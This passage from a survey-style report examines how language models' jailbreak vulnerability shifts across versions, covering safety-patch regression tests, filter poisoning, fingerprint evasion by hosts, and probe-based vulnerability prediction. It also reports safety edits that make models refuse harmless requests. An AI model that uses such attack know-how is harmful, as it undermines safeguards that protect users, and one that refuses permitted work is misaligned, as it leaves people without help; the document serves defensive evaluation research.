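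OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to break earlier GPT models. This favours the newer model, just as the rerun attacks favoured Gemini 3 Pro over Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Arena. Such prompts can show that old weaknesses have shrunk but are poorly suited to finding new ones.

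Two features of OpenAI's tests reduce the concern that Astra had merely learned to refuse familiar attacks. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also ran adaptive attackers that revised their approach over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt within a given budget. Astra also did better than earlier models against these adaptive attackers, even though they were quite different from the ones in its training.

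A point release can also leave a model's safety scores almost unchanged. Google reports a change of 0.10 percentage points in text safety between Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* model card reports a larger change, an improvement of 3.9 points over Gemini 3 Flash. Both figures come from automated checks against Google's safety policies, not red-teaming, so a change in which jailbreaks work could go unnoticed.

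### Trends over several generations

Comparisons of many models disagree about whether newer ones are safer. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models with PandaGuard, a framework that includes 19 attack methods, and found no steady improvement with release date. Newer models varied more than older ones, and some Qwen3 models were more vulnerable than their Qwen2.5 predecessors. Without added defences, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but more than 20% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the smallest Qwen3 model they name.

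Huang and colleagues found the opposite using JailMeter, their method for judging responses. They tried 11 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models, and the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a family.

The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement. Shen and colleagues included many developers, and a new developer that does little safety training can raise the average vulnerability of recent models even if every established family is improving. This can't explain why Qwen3 did worse than Qwen2.5, though, since both belong to the same family. The trend seems to depend on the developer.

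The studies also judged success differently. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the response fully answered the original harmful question. Under this rule, small models sometimes looked safer than large ones because they could not follow a complicated attack and gave useless responses. Shen and colleagues required the highest score on a ten-point scale, which is also strict, but they wrote the attacks with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that may have been too weak to expose the flaws of the most capable models.

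Both studies used published attacks, which puts older models at a disadvantage. A developer who releases a model in 2025 can train it on attacks that appeared in 2023, but a model from early 2023 was tested on many of the same attacks without having been trained on them.

The UK AI Security Institute's work partly avoids this problem because its team looks for new attacks on each model. In a December 2025 talk, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about ten minutes with an already public attack, while the second took more than seven hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it also depends on the attackers. The team's methods improved over the same period, so the difference in time may understate the gain in robustness.

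The improvement was uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Times for the latest models also varied by developer, from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the progress mainly to deliberate investment, such as in separate classifiers that detect dangerous conversations, and much less to models becoming more capable.

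If so, each new version is likely to improve most on the subjects its developer worked on, which changes the pattern of vulnerabilities as well as their overall level. This would also explain how a developer can announce a large gain in safety while users quickly find easy jailbreaks on other subjects.

### Changes behind the same name

A deployed model can change under the same name, without a new version number to alert users. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on the same tasks. OpenAI had kept the names and published little about what had changed.

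One task consisted of 100 sensitive questions that the models should not answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. The researchers also put the questions into a well-known role-play template. Between March and June, GPT-4's rate with the template fell from 78% to 31%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 100% to 96%. Retesting GPT-3.5 with only the template would have shown a small improvement but not the increase on the plain questions.

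Both models in these results are long out of date, but a single name can still refer to more than one model. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna to replace GPT-5.5 Instant. People who used Sol or Luna in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or in ChatGPT Work still got the July versions. OpenAI announced this and labelled the versions by month, but a study that reported only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would leave readers unsure which version it had tested.

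The same ambiguity affects comparisons between generations. In the Astra system card, the scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested when those models launched. This is a sensible way to compare the models users can choose between today, but it means readers can't assume that a model's scores in successive system cards describe the same version.

A developer can change a model's vulnerability profile without changing its weights. Adding the Claude.ai system prompt cut Fable 5.1's share of harmful responses from 5.3% to about 0.5%, a larger change than that between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Rewriting or removing such a prompt could quickly undo much of that reduction. A new filter setting could also change the profile quickly for the topics it covers, and outsiders would see only that some attacks had started or stopped working.

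Some services let customers choose a dated version of a model, which keeps the weights fixed but not necessarily the filters. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can keep both fixed. For any other hosted model, a vulnerability profile describes the service on the day of the test, and an outsider who later measures a different profile may be unable to tell whether the model, its instructions or its filters have changed.

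## Safety patches and regression tests

A developer who learns of a new jailbreak can train the model on more refusals, add or retrain a filter, edit the model's internal activity as it runs, or rewrite the system prompt. A good patch stops the reported attack and its variants without making anything else worse. Resending the reported prompt checks only whether that one prompt still works.

The kinds of patch differ in how much of the vulnerability profile they can change.

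| Patch | What it changes | Effect on the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's weights | Can raise or lower any success rate |
| New filter | Which prompts reach the model, or which responses reach the user | Lowers the rates of attacks it recognizes |
| Activation edit | Internal activity while the model reads or writes | Can raise or lower any rate, though some edits act only on suspicious prompts |
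| New system prompt | The instructions before each conversation | Can raise or lower any rate, often unevenly |

A newly added filter can only block jailbreaks, but retraining an existing filter can make a failed jailbreak succeed, since the new version may let through something the old one caught. Neither change fixes the weaknesses of the model itself, which are exposed again if the developer removes the filter.

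### Filters retrained within hours

Filters often miss attack styles that their training didn't cover. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard, a widely used filter, on three styles. The filter caught 50% of the attacks in one style, 20% in another and 12% in the third.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer could patch a filter after seeing one successful example of each of six attacks. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations per attack, using the same technique for other harmful requests, and the researchers trained the filter on these and on harmless prompts. Averaged over three chat models, this cut the success rate by 99.6% on new prompts from the same attacks and by 93.6% on variants the filter had not seen, such as a different cipher. Without the imitations, 12% of attacks in the combined test sets still succeeded, compared with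 about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

A simpler patch blocked prompts that matched certain text patterns. It reduced the success of the original attacks more than 15-fold but lost far more of its effect on the variants.

Refusals of harmless requests barely rose with the retrained filter. However, Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep refusals constant, and their harmless requests were everyday chats without inappropriate content. Few of these would resemble a jailbreak, so the test couldn't show whether the filter had started to block requests such as innocent role-play. Attackers may also be able to misuse this kind of patching by tampering with the collected jailbreaks. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), this caused the retrained filter to block 98% of harmless requests on a chosen topic.

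*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. When staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains a small filter on these and on examples kept from earlier rounds. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

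The harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones, which seems to prevent much of the over-blocking. Before its role-play patch, the filter caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Afterwards it caught 97.7% and blocked only 1.7%. The patches also worked on attacks that Ming and colleagues reproduced from published research and had not used in training. For role-play, the filter's score on such an attack rose from 82 to 98 out of 100. (The score, called F1, falls both when the filter misses harmful prompts and when it blocks harmless ones.)

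Scores on older threats and general benchmarks mostly held steady. In the role-play round, an extra training stage improved the filter on all five threats covered so far. It also lowered the score from 73.2 to 68.7 on requests disguised in mathematical notation, a threat not yet covered, and a test suite made up only of known threats would have missed that drop.

Patches can also work much better on some attacks than on others. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) tested one patch for each of seven families of attack on AI agents, such as a check for authorization before a sensitive action. The patches lowered success rates by 36 points on average, but fictional framing and faked trust still succeeded 33 points more often than the other five families did on average.

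### Side effects of activation edits

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on prompts close to the original attack. They collected 50 confirmed failures for each of eight open models. For each failure, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as rewordings and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five neighbours kept the structure of the harmful request, and the other five used its key words in an innocent question.

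The researchers then tried four edits that push the model's activations toward refusal. AST does this on every prompt, while CAST does it only when the activations resemble those on harmful prompts. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer adjust the strength of the push to the prompt. The table shows averages for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and separate results for the much larger Llama-4-Scout.

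| Edit | Harmful refused (%), four models | Harmless answered (%), four models | Harmful refused (%), Scout | Harmless answered (%), Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 98.4 | 18.0 | 98.6 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 | 79.7 | 74.8 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 84.2 |
| AST | 90.2 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 94.5 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 80.3 | 44.6 | 94.6 |

On the smaller models, AST blocked more harmful prompts than any other edit but also refused almost half of the harmless ones. On Scout it was among the mildest edits, so an edit's side effects on one model don't reliably predict its side effects on another.

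General benchmarks can miss this damage. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. The unnecessary refusals also had different causes. Most of the harmless requests that the same Llama model refused with AlphaSteer had a familiar structure, while most of those that Gemma 3 4B refused with CAST contained suspicious words.

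The harmful score combines the original prompt with its variants, so it can't show whether an edit stopped one and missed the other. Canesse and colleagues also tuned the edits on the same kinds of prompts as the test used, which probably makes the results on variants look better than they would against a real attacker. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), attacks designed to evade one defence based on internal activity succeeded about half the time.

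Stronger protection need not cause more unnecessary refusals. *TERM* (2026), another defence that acts while the model runs, blocked the most jailbreaks and refused the fewest harmless prompts in a comparison with seven other defences on three models. The comparison didn't use PatchBench's measures, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

### Refusal training and system prompts

The evidence on refusal training is less direct. Chang and colleagues found that replacing a model's safety examples changed its vulnerability pattern mainly on attacks that resembled those examples. Adding refusal examples may also work best on attacks that resemble them, but a patch normally keeps the existing examples, so its effect could be smaller than that of replacing them.

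The nearest test of changed instructions is a defence in *Rapid Response* that adds a short reminder of the model's principles to the end of the user's prompt. It sometimes worked better on variants than on the original attacks. Without imitations to learn from, it beat both the retrained filter and the text patterns, but it hardly improved when imitations were available and fell behind. A reminder may help a little against many attacks because it doesn't depend on recognizing any one of them. Its effects may also be uneven, like those of the role prompts described earlier.

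### Negative flips

Researchers who study model updates call a test item a negative flip if the old version got it right and the new one gets it wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as:

**negative flip rate = items that only the old version got right / all items**

For jailbreaks, a negative flip is a prompt that failed against the old version and succeeds against the new one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts succeed before an update and 50 succeed after it, but only 20 prompts succeed both times. The success rate stays at 5%, although the update seems to have blocked 30 prompts and let 30 others through. The negative flip rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also calculates the share of the new version's errors that the old version didn't make, which here is 30 out of 50,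 or 60%.

Negative flips are common in ordinary tasks, even when a new version is better on average. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates above 60% in some cases, with more flips when the average gain was small. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates of open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On one coding benchmark, each new version failed at least 8% of the problems that the old version had solved.

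Going back to the old version also causes flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used Llama models to judge search results. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. A company that undoes an update because of one new jailbreak may bring back many that the update had fixed.

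Testers would save work if they could predict which items will flip. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, such as the model's confidence and how far the update had shifted its output probabilities, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. The old version's low confidence in an answer helped identify flips on multiple-choice questions but was close to useless on one of the two coding benchmarks. Unlike jailbreak tests, these tasks have correct answers and don't involve refusals, but the results give no reason to think a tester could safely skip most of a jailbreak suite.

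Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks on image classifiers. They searched for a new attack on each version instead of replaying old ones. An image counts as a flip if the search finds no successful attack on the old classifier but finds one on the new. New classifiers had such flips even when they were more robust on average. The researchers reduced the flips by penalizing the new classifier during training for departing from the old one's behaviour on images where the old one had withstood attack.

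### Building the test suite

A regression test for jailbreaks can start from old failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that companies keep a frozen suite of important cases and past failures, and rerun it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. A change in settings is also a reason to rerun the suite. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%.

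A regression suite needs prompts that the old version resisted as well as prompts it failed on, because old failures alone can't reveal a new weakness. Old failures also make almost any patch look effective. If 50 prompts each succeed on 40% of tries and a tester chose them after seeing each one succeed once, only about 20 will succeed on the next try, even if the model hasn't changed. The tester should therefore rerun the old version alongside the new one.

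Testing a patch on variants of the prompts that caused the old failures shows whether it stops more than those exact prompts. Some of these variants should be ones the developer did not use to make the patch.

The tester should also run fresh adaptive attacks against each version, with the same attacker and the same number of tries. Replaying attacks developed on the old version favours the new one. Fresh attacks can also reveal regressions where the old version seemed strong, as with persuasion in Fable 5.1.

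Regression tests use harmless prompts to detect over-refusal. Without them, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Everyday requests show whether ordinary users will notice the patch, but harmless prompts that closely resemble the ones it targets, like those in PatchBench, are more likely to reveal damage.

### Separating changes from chance

If a prompt's success rate stays at p, two single responses to it will give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). For a prompt that succeeds half the time, this happens in half of all comparisons.

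Chance alone could therefore produce the earlier example with 30 fixed and 30 newly broken prompts. Suppose 125 of the 1,000 prompts succeed on 40% of tries and the rest never do. If the same model is tested twice, on average 50 prompts will succeed in each test and 20 will succeed in both, leaving 30 that succeed only in the first test and 30 only in the second. Testing the old version twice shows how many flips to expect from chance.

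*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a real case of this ambiguity. A database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change in the service as the cause, but random variation could also explain the failure.

Repeated sampling helps identify prompts whose success rates really changed between versions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) borrows a method from clinical psychology for testing whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. The method divides the change in a prompt's success rate by the error expected from sampling, and counts the change as reliable if the ratio exceeds 1.96. For a prompt with a success rate near 50%, the change must be more than about 31 percentage points with 20 responses per version, or 14 with 100.

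Even this rule gives false alarms about 5% of the time, so it would flag about 50 of 1,000 unchanged prompts with varying results. Testers can run the flagged prompts again and keep only those whose results still differ.

### The paired test and the number of prompts

To test whether the overall success rate has changed, testers can use McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for two models on the same items. With one response per prompt, it ignores prompts that gave the same result on both versions and compares the two kinds of flip:

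**χ² = (newly broken − fixed)² / (newly broken + fixed)**

In McNemar's test, a χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If an update fixes 30 prompts and breaks 30 others, χ² is zero, because the test only measures the difference between those two counts. Showing that an update has exchanged one set of weaknesses for another therefore requires comparing the results prompt by prompt.

If instead the update fixes 30 prompts and breaks 50, the success rate rises from 5% to 7% and χ² is 400/80, or 5, which is significant. The same rise would fall just short of significance in a test that treated the results as two unrelated samples of 1,000 prompts.

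The number of prompts needed depends on how small a change the tester wants to detect. For independent samples, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power), it is roughly:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 1,060 prompts per version. Using the same prompts for both versions reduces this number if the two versions tend to give the same result on each prompt. If 4% of prompts succeed only after the update and 1% succeed only before it, McNemar's test requires about 430 prompts.

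Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed to detect a change. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that accounts for the number of responses. Suppose every vulnerable prompt succeeds on 40% of tries, and an update raises the share of vulnerable prompts from 12.5% to 20%, so the average success rate rises from 5% to 8%. A paired comparison would need about 780 prompts with one response each, or about 130 prompts with 20 responses each. The second plan needs more than three times as many responses in total.

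These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Twenty rewordings of one request often succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 20 unrelated prompts. If results within each group of 20 correlate at 0.1, the tester needs 2.9 times as many prompts, about 3,100 instead of 1,060.

### Why fixed suites go stale

A fixed suite of test prompts makes versions easy to compare, but its results mean less once developers train on it. The model may learn to refuse those prompts, or ones that look like them, without becoming much harder to attack in other ways. This may partly explain why published attacks succeed less often on newer models, as Huang and colleagues found, and why fixed encodings almost never worked on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

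A suite can become less useful as a test even if developers never copy its prompts. Results from Chang and colleagues suggest that training on other prompts from the same source may be enough to cause this. Publishing a suite makes it easier for outsiders to check results but also easier for developers to train on it. Ming and colleagues released nine test sets for their new threats, and later filters may have been trained on them.

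One remedy is to keep part of the suite private and replace another part for each release. Suppose the attack success rate falls from 20% to 2% on the old prompts but only from 20% to 15% on equally difficult new ones. Most of the apparent gain is then specific to the old prompts. This comparison requires running both model versions on the new prompts, because the new prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones.

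Old prompts are still worth keeping because a later version may lose an earlier patch, particularly if it has a new base model. But when nearly all of them fail, their low success rate is no longer good evidence that a model is robust.

### Release thresholds

A company also has to decide how large a regression should stop a release. Sangfor's system deploys a new filter automatically only if the filter scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The rule doesn't cover threats the company hasn't identified yet, so the drop on requests in mathematical notation would not have stopped the release.

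Cisco has proposed rules for chat models. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. They recommend that developers publish attack success rates for five families of multi-turn strategy with every release. The average success rate across all models was similar for each family, from 20% to 30%, but within each family the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

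They also recommend holding a release for review if the success rate rises by more than 3 points for any of the three most successful prompt techniques or the three most vulnerable content types. They recommend a manual review when single-turn and multi-turn success rates differ by more than 15 points, as they did for eight of the 15 models. GPT-5.4's rates were 2.7% for single-turn attacks and 24.7% for multi-turn attacks.

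The 3-point threshold is too small for such narrow categories. Cisco chose it to exceed the largest margin of error for any model in the single-turn test, 2.11 points, but that margin applies to a model's average over all 2,006 prompts. The most successful technique, which involves impersonation, worked 37.5% of the time. At that rate, testers would need about 2,000 independent prompts per release for this technique alone before a 3-point rise exceeded the margin of error. With 100 prompts, an unchanged model would show a rise of more than 3 points about 30% of the time by chance. Using the same prompts for both releases would reduce false alarms, as would repeated sampling. Conley and Chang warn against treating results from small categories as stable.

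Checking only the worst categories can also miss a regression elsewhere. Persuasion almost never worked on Fable 5, so checking only that model's greatest weaknesses would have missed the rise in persuasion's success rate on Fable 5.1. Publishing results for every strategy, as Cisco also recommends, would have revealed the rise if persuasion was among the strategies tested.

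## Identifying a model or predicting its weaknesses from a few probes

If vulnerability profiles are stable, testers who have measured many models should be able to learn something about a new one from a few prompts instead of thousands. They can try to identify it and look up the known weaknesses of the model it descends from, or they can ignore its origin and estimate how often attacks will succeed. Identification works well when nobody tries to prevent it. Predicting a model's overall level of vulnerability also works well, but there is much less evidence that testers can predict its particular weaknesses.

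### Prompts that mark a model's descendants

Most research on identifying models is about ownership. A developer who publishes weights under a restrictive licence may suspect that a commercial service is running a modified copy. To check, the developer needs prompts that copies answer like the original but other models answer differently.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes such prompts with a technique borrowed from prompt injection. Each prompt asks for a random word, then adds text that a search program optimized until the original model slightly preferred one word to another, such as "cat" to "dog". The preference has to be slight because a prompt that pushed every model strongly towards "cat" wouldn't distinguish between them. The search also keeps all other words unlikely, so that a small change to the model doesn't make it choose a third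 word.

Hu and colleagues made 300 of these prompts for each of five open models. Their suspects were 463 fine-tunes and 230 quantized copies of those models, all from a public model library, and they counted how many of the 300 preferences each suspect shared. To estimate chance agreement, they tested 13 unrelated models and set the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above those models' average.

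With access to the suspect's word probabilities, the method recognized 90 to 97% of the fine-tunes and 88 to 96% of the quantized copies, depending on the parent. From text alone, it recognized 87 to 96% of the fine-tunes and 81 to 98% of the quantized copies. It also recognized 64 of 70 merged models, which combine the weights of Llama 3 8B with those of other models. The false-match rate never exceeded 1.5%, but the unrelated suspects in each test all descended from the other four models, so this rate is based on few independent comparisons.

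Working from text alone takes 30,000 responses, 100 for each prompt. Chang and colleagues needed only 1,000 responses to identify a pretraining run, but they were choosing from a known list of 75.

Hu and colleagues' prompts test a harmless preference between words, so a match shows where a model comes from but not how vulnerable it is. An attacker could still use the match to decide which attacks to try first, because many attacks developed on a parent model also work on its fine-tunes.

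Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, explain why marks of this kind can survive fine-tuning. Their prompts are strings of text that almost never occur in practice, so the examples in a fine-tuning dataset have little influence on how the model responds to them. For a single training step, they put an upper limit on how much the log-probability of the expected answer can change. Leaving out a small correction, it is:

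**change ≤ η × L² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)]**

Here η is the learning rate, L is the largest possible gradient, ρ is the share of the fine-tuning data that consists of rare prompts, and n is the number of examples in the step. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term in the brackets is small because ρ is small, and the second because the effects of many ordinary examples mostly cancel out. But Tsai and colleagues assume this cancellation rather than prove it, and small changes could add up over the many steps of a real fine-tune.

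The experiments are more convincing than the proof. Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five datasets each, and on average 93 to 100% of the marks still worked, depending on the parent. With ordinary GCG prompts, only 23 to 63% still worked, a loss closer to what Tan and colleagues found for jailbreaks. Part of the improvement comes from optimizing each prompt on several versions of the model at once. Between 20 and 100% of the marks worked on nine public descendants of Llama 2 7B, and none worked on five unrelated models.

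### Refusal directions as a mark of origin

Someone with access to a suspect model's weights can use its safety training as a fingerprint. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) calculated each model's refusal direction, averaged it over the middle layers and compared the averages between models by cosine similarity.

| Change to the model | Similarity to the parent |
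|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.97–0.99 |
| Adapters | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging | 0.67–0.79 |
| Deliberate removal of refusals | about 0.5 |
| None (unrelated model) | below 0.1 |

The method identified the right parent for all 76 derivatives in the main test, choosing among six families. With a threshold of 0.2, it also produced no false matches among eight independently trained models. Heavier changes weakened the fingerprint: a pruned Llama model, with many of its weights removed, had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other descendants of the same parent.

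Xu and Sheng suggest that a drop to about 0.5 could reveal that someone has tampered with a model's safety training. But a model trained on another model's outputs scored 0.53 to 0.63 against most of its relatives, so a score in that range could also have an innocent cause.

Refusal directions are much better for identifying a training run than for predicting its weaknesses. The separate runs that Chang and colleagues compared would look unrelated if judged by their refusal directions, yet they failed on many of the same prompts.

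### When the host tries to avoid detection

These tests mostly involve models modified for ordinary reasons. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes a host who wants to hide a model's origin while keeping the model useful to customers. The host has the weights and knows how the identification method works, but doesn't know the owner's secret prompts.

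Nasery and colleagues tried this against ten methods. For nine of them, 94 to 100% of the owner's checks failed, and the model usually lost less than 10% of its score on four ordinary benchmarks. For the tenth, 65% of the checks failed.

Most of the ten methods plant secret questions and answers in the model before its release. The owner then looks for the exact answer. The model tends to give this answer with unusual confidence, so the host can detect and avoid it. Other methods use optimized prompts that look like gibberish, which the host can refuse to answer. One of these methods was an earlier version of the method by Tsai and colleagues, and nearly every check failed.

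The most resistant method plants a statistical preference for certain words, which the owner detects across a whole response. Even the 65% failure rate would probably not hide such a model, because if the owner sent 100 queries, about 35 responses would still pass a test that an unmarked model should pass only about once. The host could hide the model better by identifying the subject the queries come from and blocking it.

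Making the prompts look more natural helps them pass filters but makes the mark less likely to survive fine-tuning. When Tsai and colleagues did this for Llama 2 7B, a filter for improbable text rejected 20% of the prompts instead of 100%, but the share that still worked after fine-tuning fell from 100% to 80%. Making the text even more natural reduced rejections to 10%, but only 60% of the prompts still worked after fine-tuning.

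Hu and colleagues' method was not among the ten, but they tested it against a host they set up themselves. A filter for improbable text let through 81% of their prompts, which were enough to recognize most copies. They then had the host fine-tune the copies to escape detection. When the host knew only the general idea of the method, Hu and colleagues could still recognize 97% of the copies they had recognized before. That share fell to 17% when the host also knew the search settings and the fixed part of the prompts, and to zero when the host knew everything about the method.

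Nasery and colleagues did not test methods that require the weights, and Xu and Sheng have not tried to remove a refusal direction. For now, a match is good evidence of a model's origin, but failing to find one is weak evidence against that origin if the host had a reason to hide it.

The provider of a hosted model may replace it without telling customers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose two checks that use safety benchmarks. A 40-question test can show whether the model's level has changed by more than measurement error would explain. To detect a replacement with the same level, the customer has to compare individual responses with older ones from the model the provider claims to be running. The researchers tried this second check on 16 services with 500 questions each. Even an unchanged service gives somewhat different responses each time, so they first measured how often a service's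 responses differed when it was asked the same questions again.

### A map of models

Identification helps only if someone has already tested the model's parent. Helm and colleagues developed a way to estimate a new model's vulnerability without knowing its origin, using only the text of its responses:

1. Send the same set of prompts (probes) to the new model and to models with known attack success rates.
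2. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning.
3. Calculate how far apart each pair of models is, based on their responses to the same probes.
4. Place the models on a map with a few dimensions, usually eight, that preserves these distances as well as possible.
5. Predict the new model's success rate from those of its neighbours on the map.

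The distance in the third step is:

**distance = √(average over all probes of the squared distance between the two responses)**

If two models' responses are 0.3 apart on one probe and 0.4 apart on another, the distance between the models is about 0.35. The map uses only the similarity of the new model's responses to other models' responses, so a judge doesn't have to mark the new responses.

Helm and colleagues collected responses from 82 models by 24 providers and used 79 of them to test predictions. They took the full set of 2,622 probes from the last turns of multi-turn attacks and sent each one as a single prompt. In each of 200 trials, they treated 50 models as known and predicted the success rates of the other 29.

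One goal was to find the most vulnerable quarter of models. Predictions were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged models that belong to that quarter and recall is the share of that quarter that the method flags. The area is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0.25 for random guesses. Combining the map with the success rate measured on the probes scored 0.84 with ten probes and 0.94 with 50, which is about 2% of the full set.

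The map accounts for only part of the 0.94. With 50 probes, the directly measured success rate received 84% of the weight in the combination, and adding the map reduced the average error by only about 0.3 percentage points. Fifty random probes already measure a model's average success rate to within about 7 points. The map is most useful when a tester can run only a few probes. With five, the typical error can be as large as 22 points, and the map reduced the average error by about 5 points.

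The Rasch formula, which gives each model a single weakness score, was more accurate than the map alone with ten or more probes. Combining the formula, the map and the measured rate gave the best results. With five probes, this combination had an average error of 10.8 points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch formula.

Helm and colleagues also predicted each model's success rate from the average of the provider's other models. With five probes, the combination of map and measured rate was more accurate than predicting from the provider. The comparison slightly disadvantages the provider-based prediction, because the researchers had to use the average of all models when a provider had only one.

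Maps based on harmless probes predicted success rates about as well as maps based on a typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues conclude that the map captures a model's general behavior rather than its weaknesses in particular categories. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent harmless text similarly. But the harmless probes came from the same jailbreak collection as the harmful ones, so everyday questions might predict success rates less well.

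The method also works for a single model with different system prompts. Across 100 system prompts, Gemma 3 4B's success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.73 with ten probes and 0.86 with 50. A company could therefore screen many versions of its system prompt with 10 to 50 probes each and save full tests for the ones that look worst.

### Choosing the most informative probes

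Helm and colleagues picked their probes at random. Tests for people often choose each question based on the answers so far, and Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to six safety benchmarks. Their formula for how much a question reveals about a model is:

**information = discrimination² × p × (1 − p)**

Here p is the estimated chance that the model responds safely, and discrimination measures how sharply the question separates safe from unsafe models. If two questions have the same discrimination, one that the model has a 50% chance of failing provides about 13 times as much information as one it has a 2% chance of failing. Easy attacks therefore usually reveal little about a robust model.

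An adaptive testing program updates its estimate of a model's safety after each response, then picks the most informative remaining question. On benchmarks where it could reproduce the ranking of models with a rank correlation above 0.90, it needed at least 80% fewer questions. The largest reduction was 99.9%, from 5,694 questions to about six. Fixed sets of well-chosen questions reduced the number by 80 to 99.8%.

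Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly found that about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several individual benchmarks. They also built a fixed 25-question test for each of the three factors they had found. The three scores describe a model better than a single score would, but they don't show whether it is more vulnerable to role-play or to encoded text.

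### Borrowing a defence from a neighbour

Helm and colleagues also used the map to choose defences. Each defence was a single example of an attack and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, they tried 220 examples and kept the one that best reduced attack success. They then tested the chosen examples on other models.

In a test on 30 models, with a judge that looks for refusal phrases, a defence from the nearest model on the map lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points on average, compared with 28.6 for a defence from the same provider's models. This 4.1-point gain is the study's headline result. Under the same judge, choosing by provider was no better than choosing a model at random. With a language model as the judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, a gain of only 0.9.

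Defences from three well-chosen models worked almost as well as those from all 23, which suggests that a company with many models doesn't have to develop a defence for each one. It may not need the map either. On the 15 models that received every defence, using the single best example for every model lowered success by 28.2 points, compared with 27.6 when the researchers used the map to choose an example for each. They could identify the best example only after testing them all, but the result gives little reason to think that different models needed different defences.

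The defences also made models refuse harmless requests more often. On the models the researchers had chosen them for, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 73% to 41% according to the phrase-based judge, and from 68% to 47% according to the language-model judge. Successful attacks fell by about as much. The examples seem to have made the models more cautious in general, with little sign that they fixed particular weaknesses.

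### Predicting the pattern

Even a perfect prediction of the level would give the same number for models A and B from the first section, so it can leave out what a defender most needs to know.

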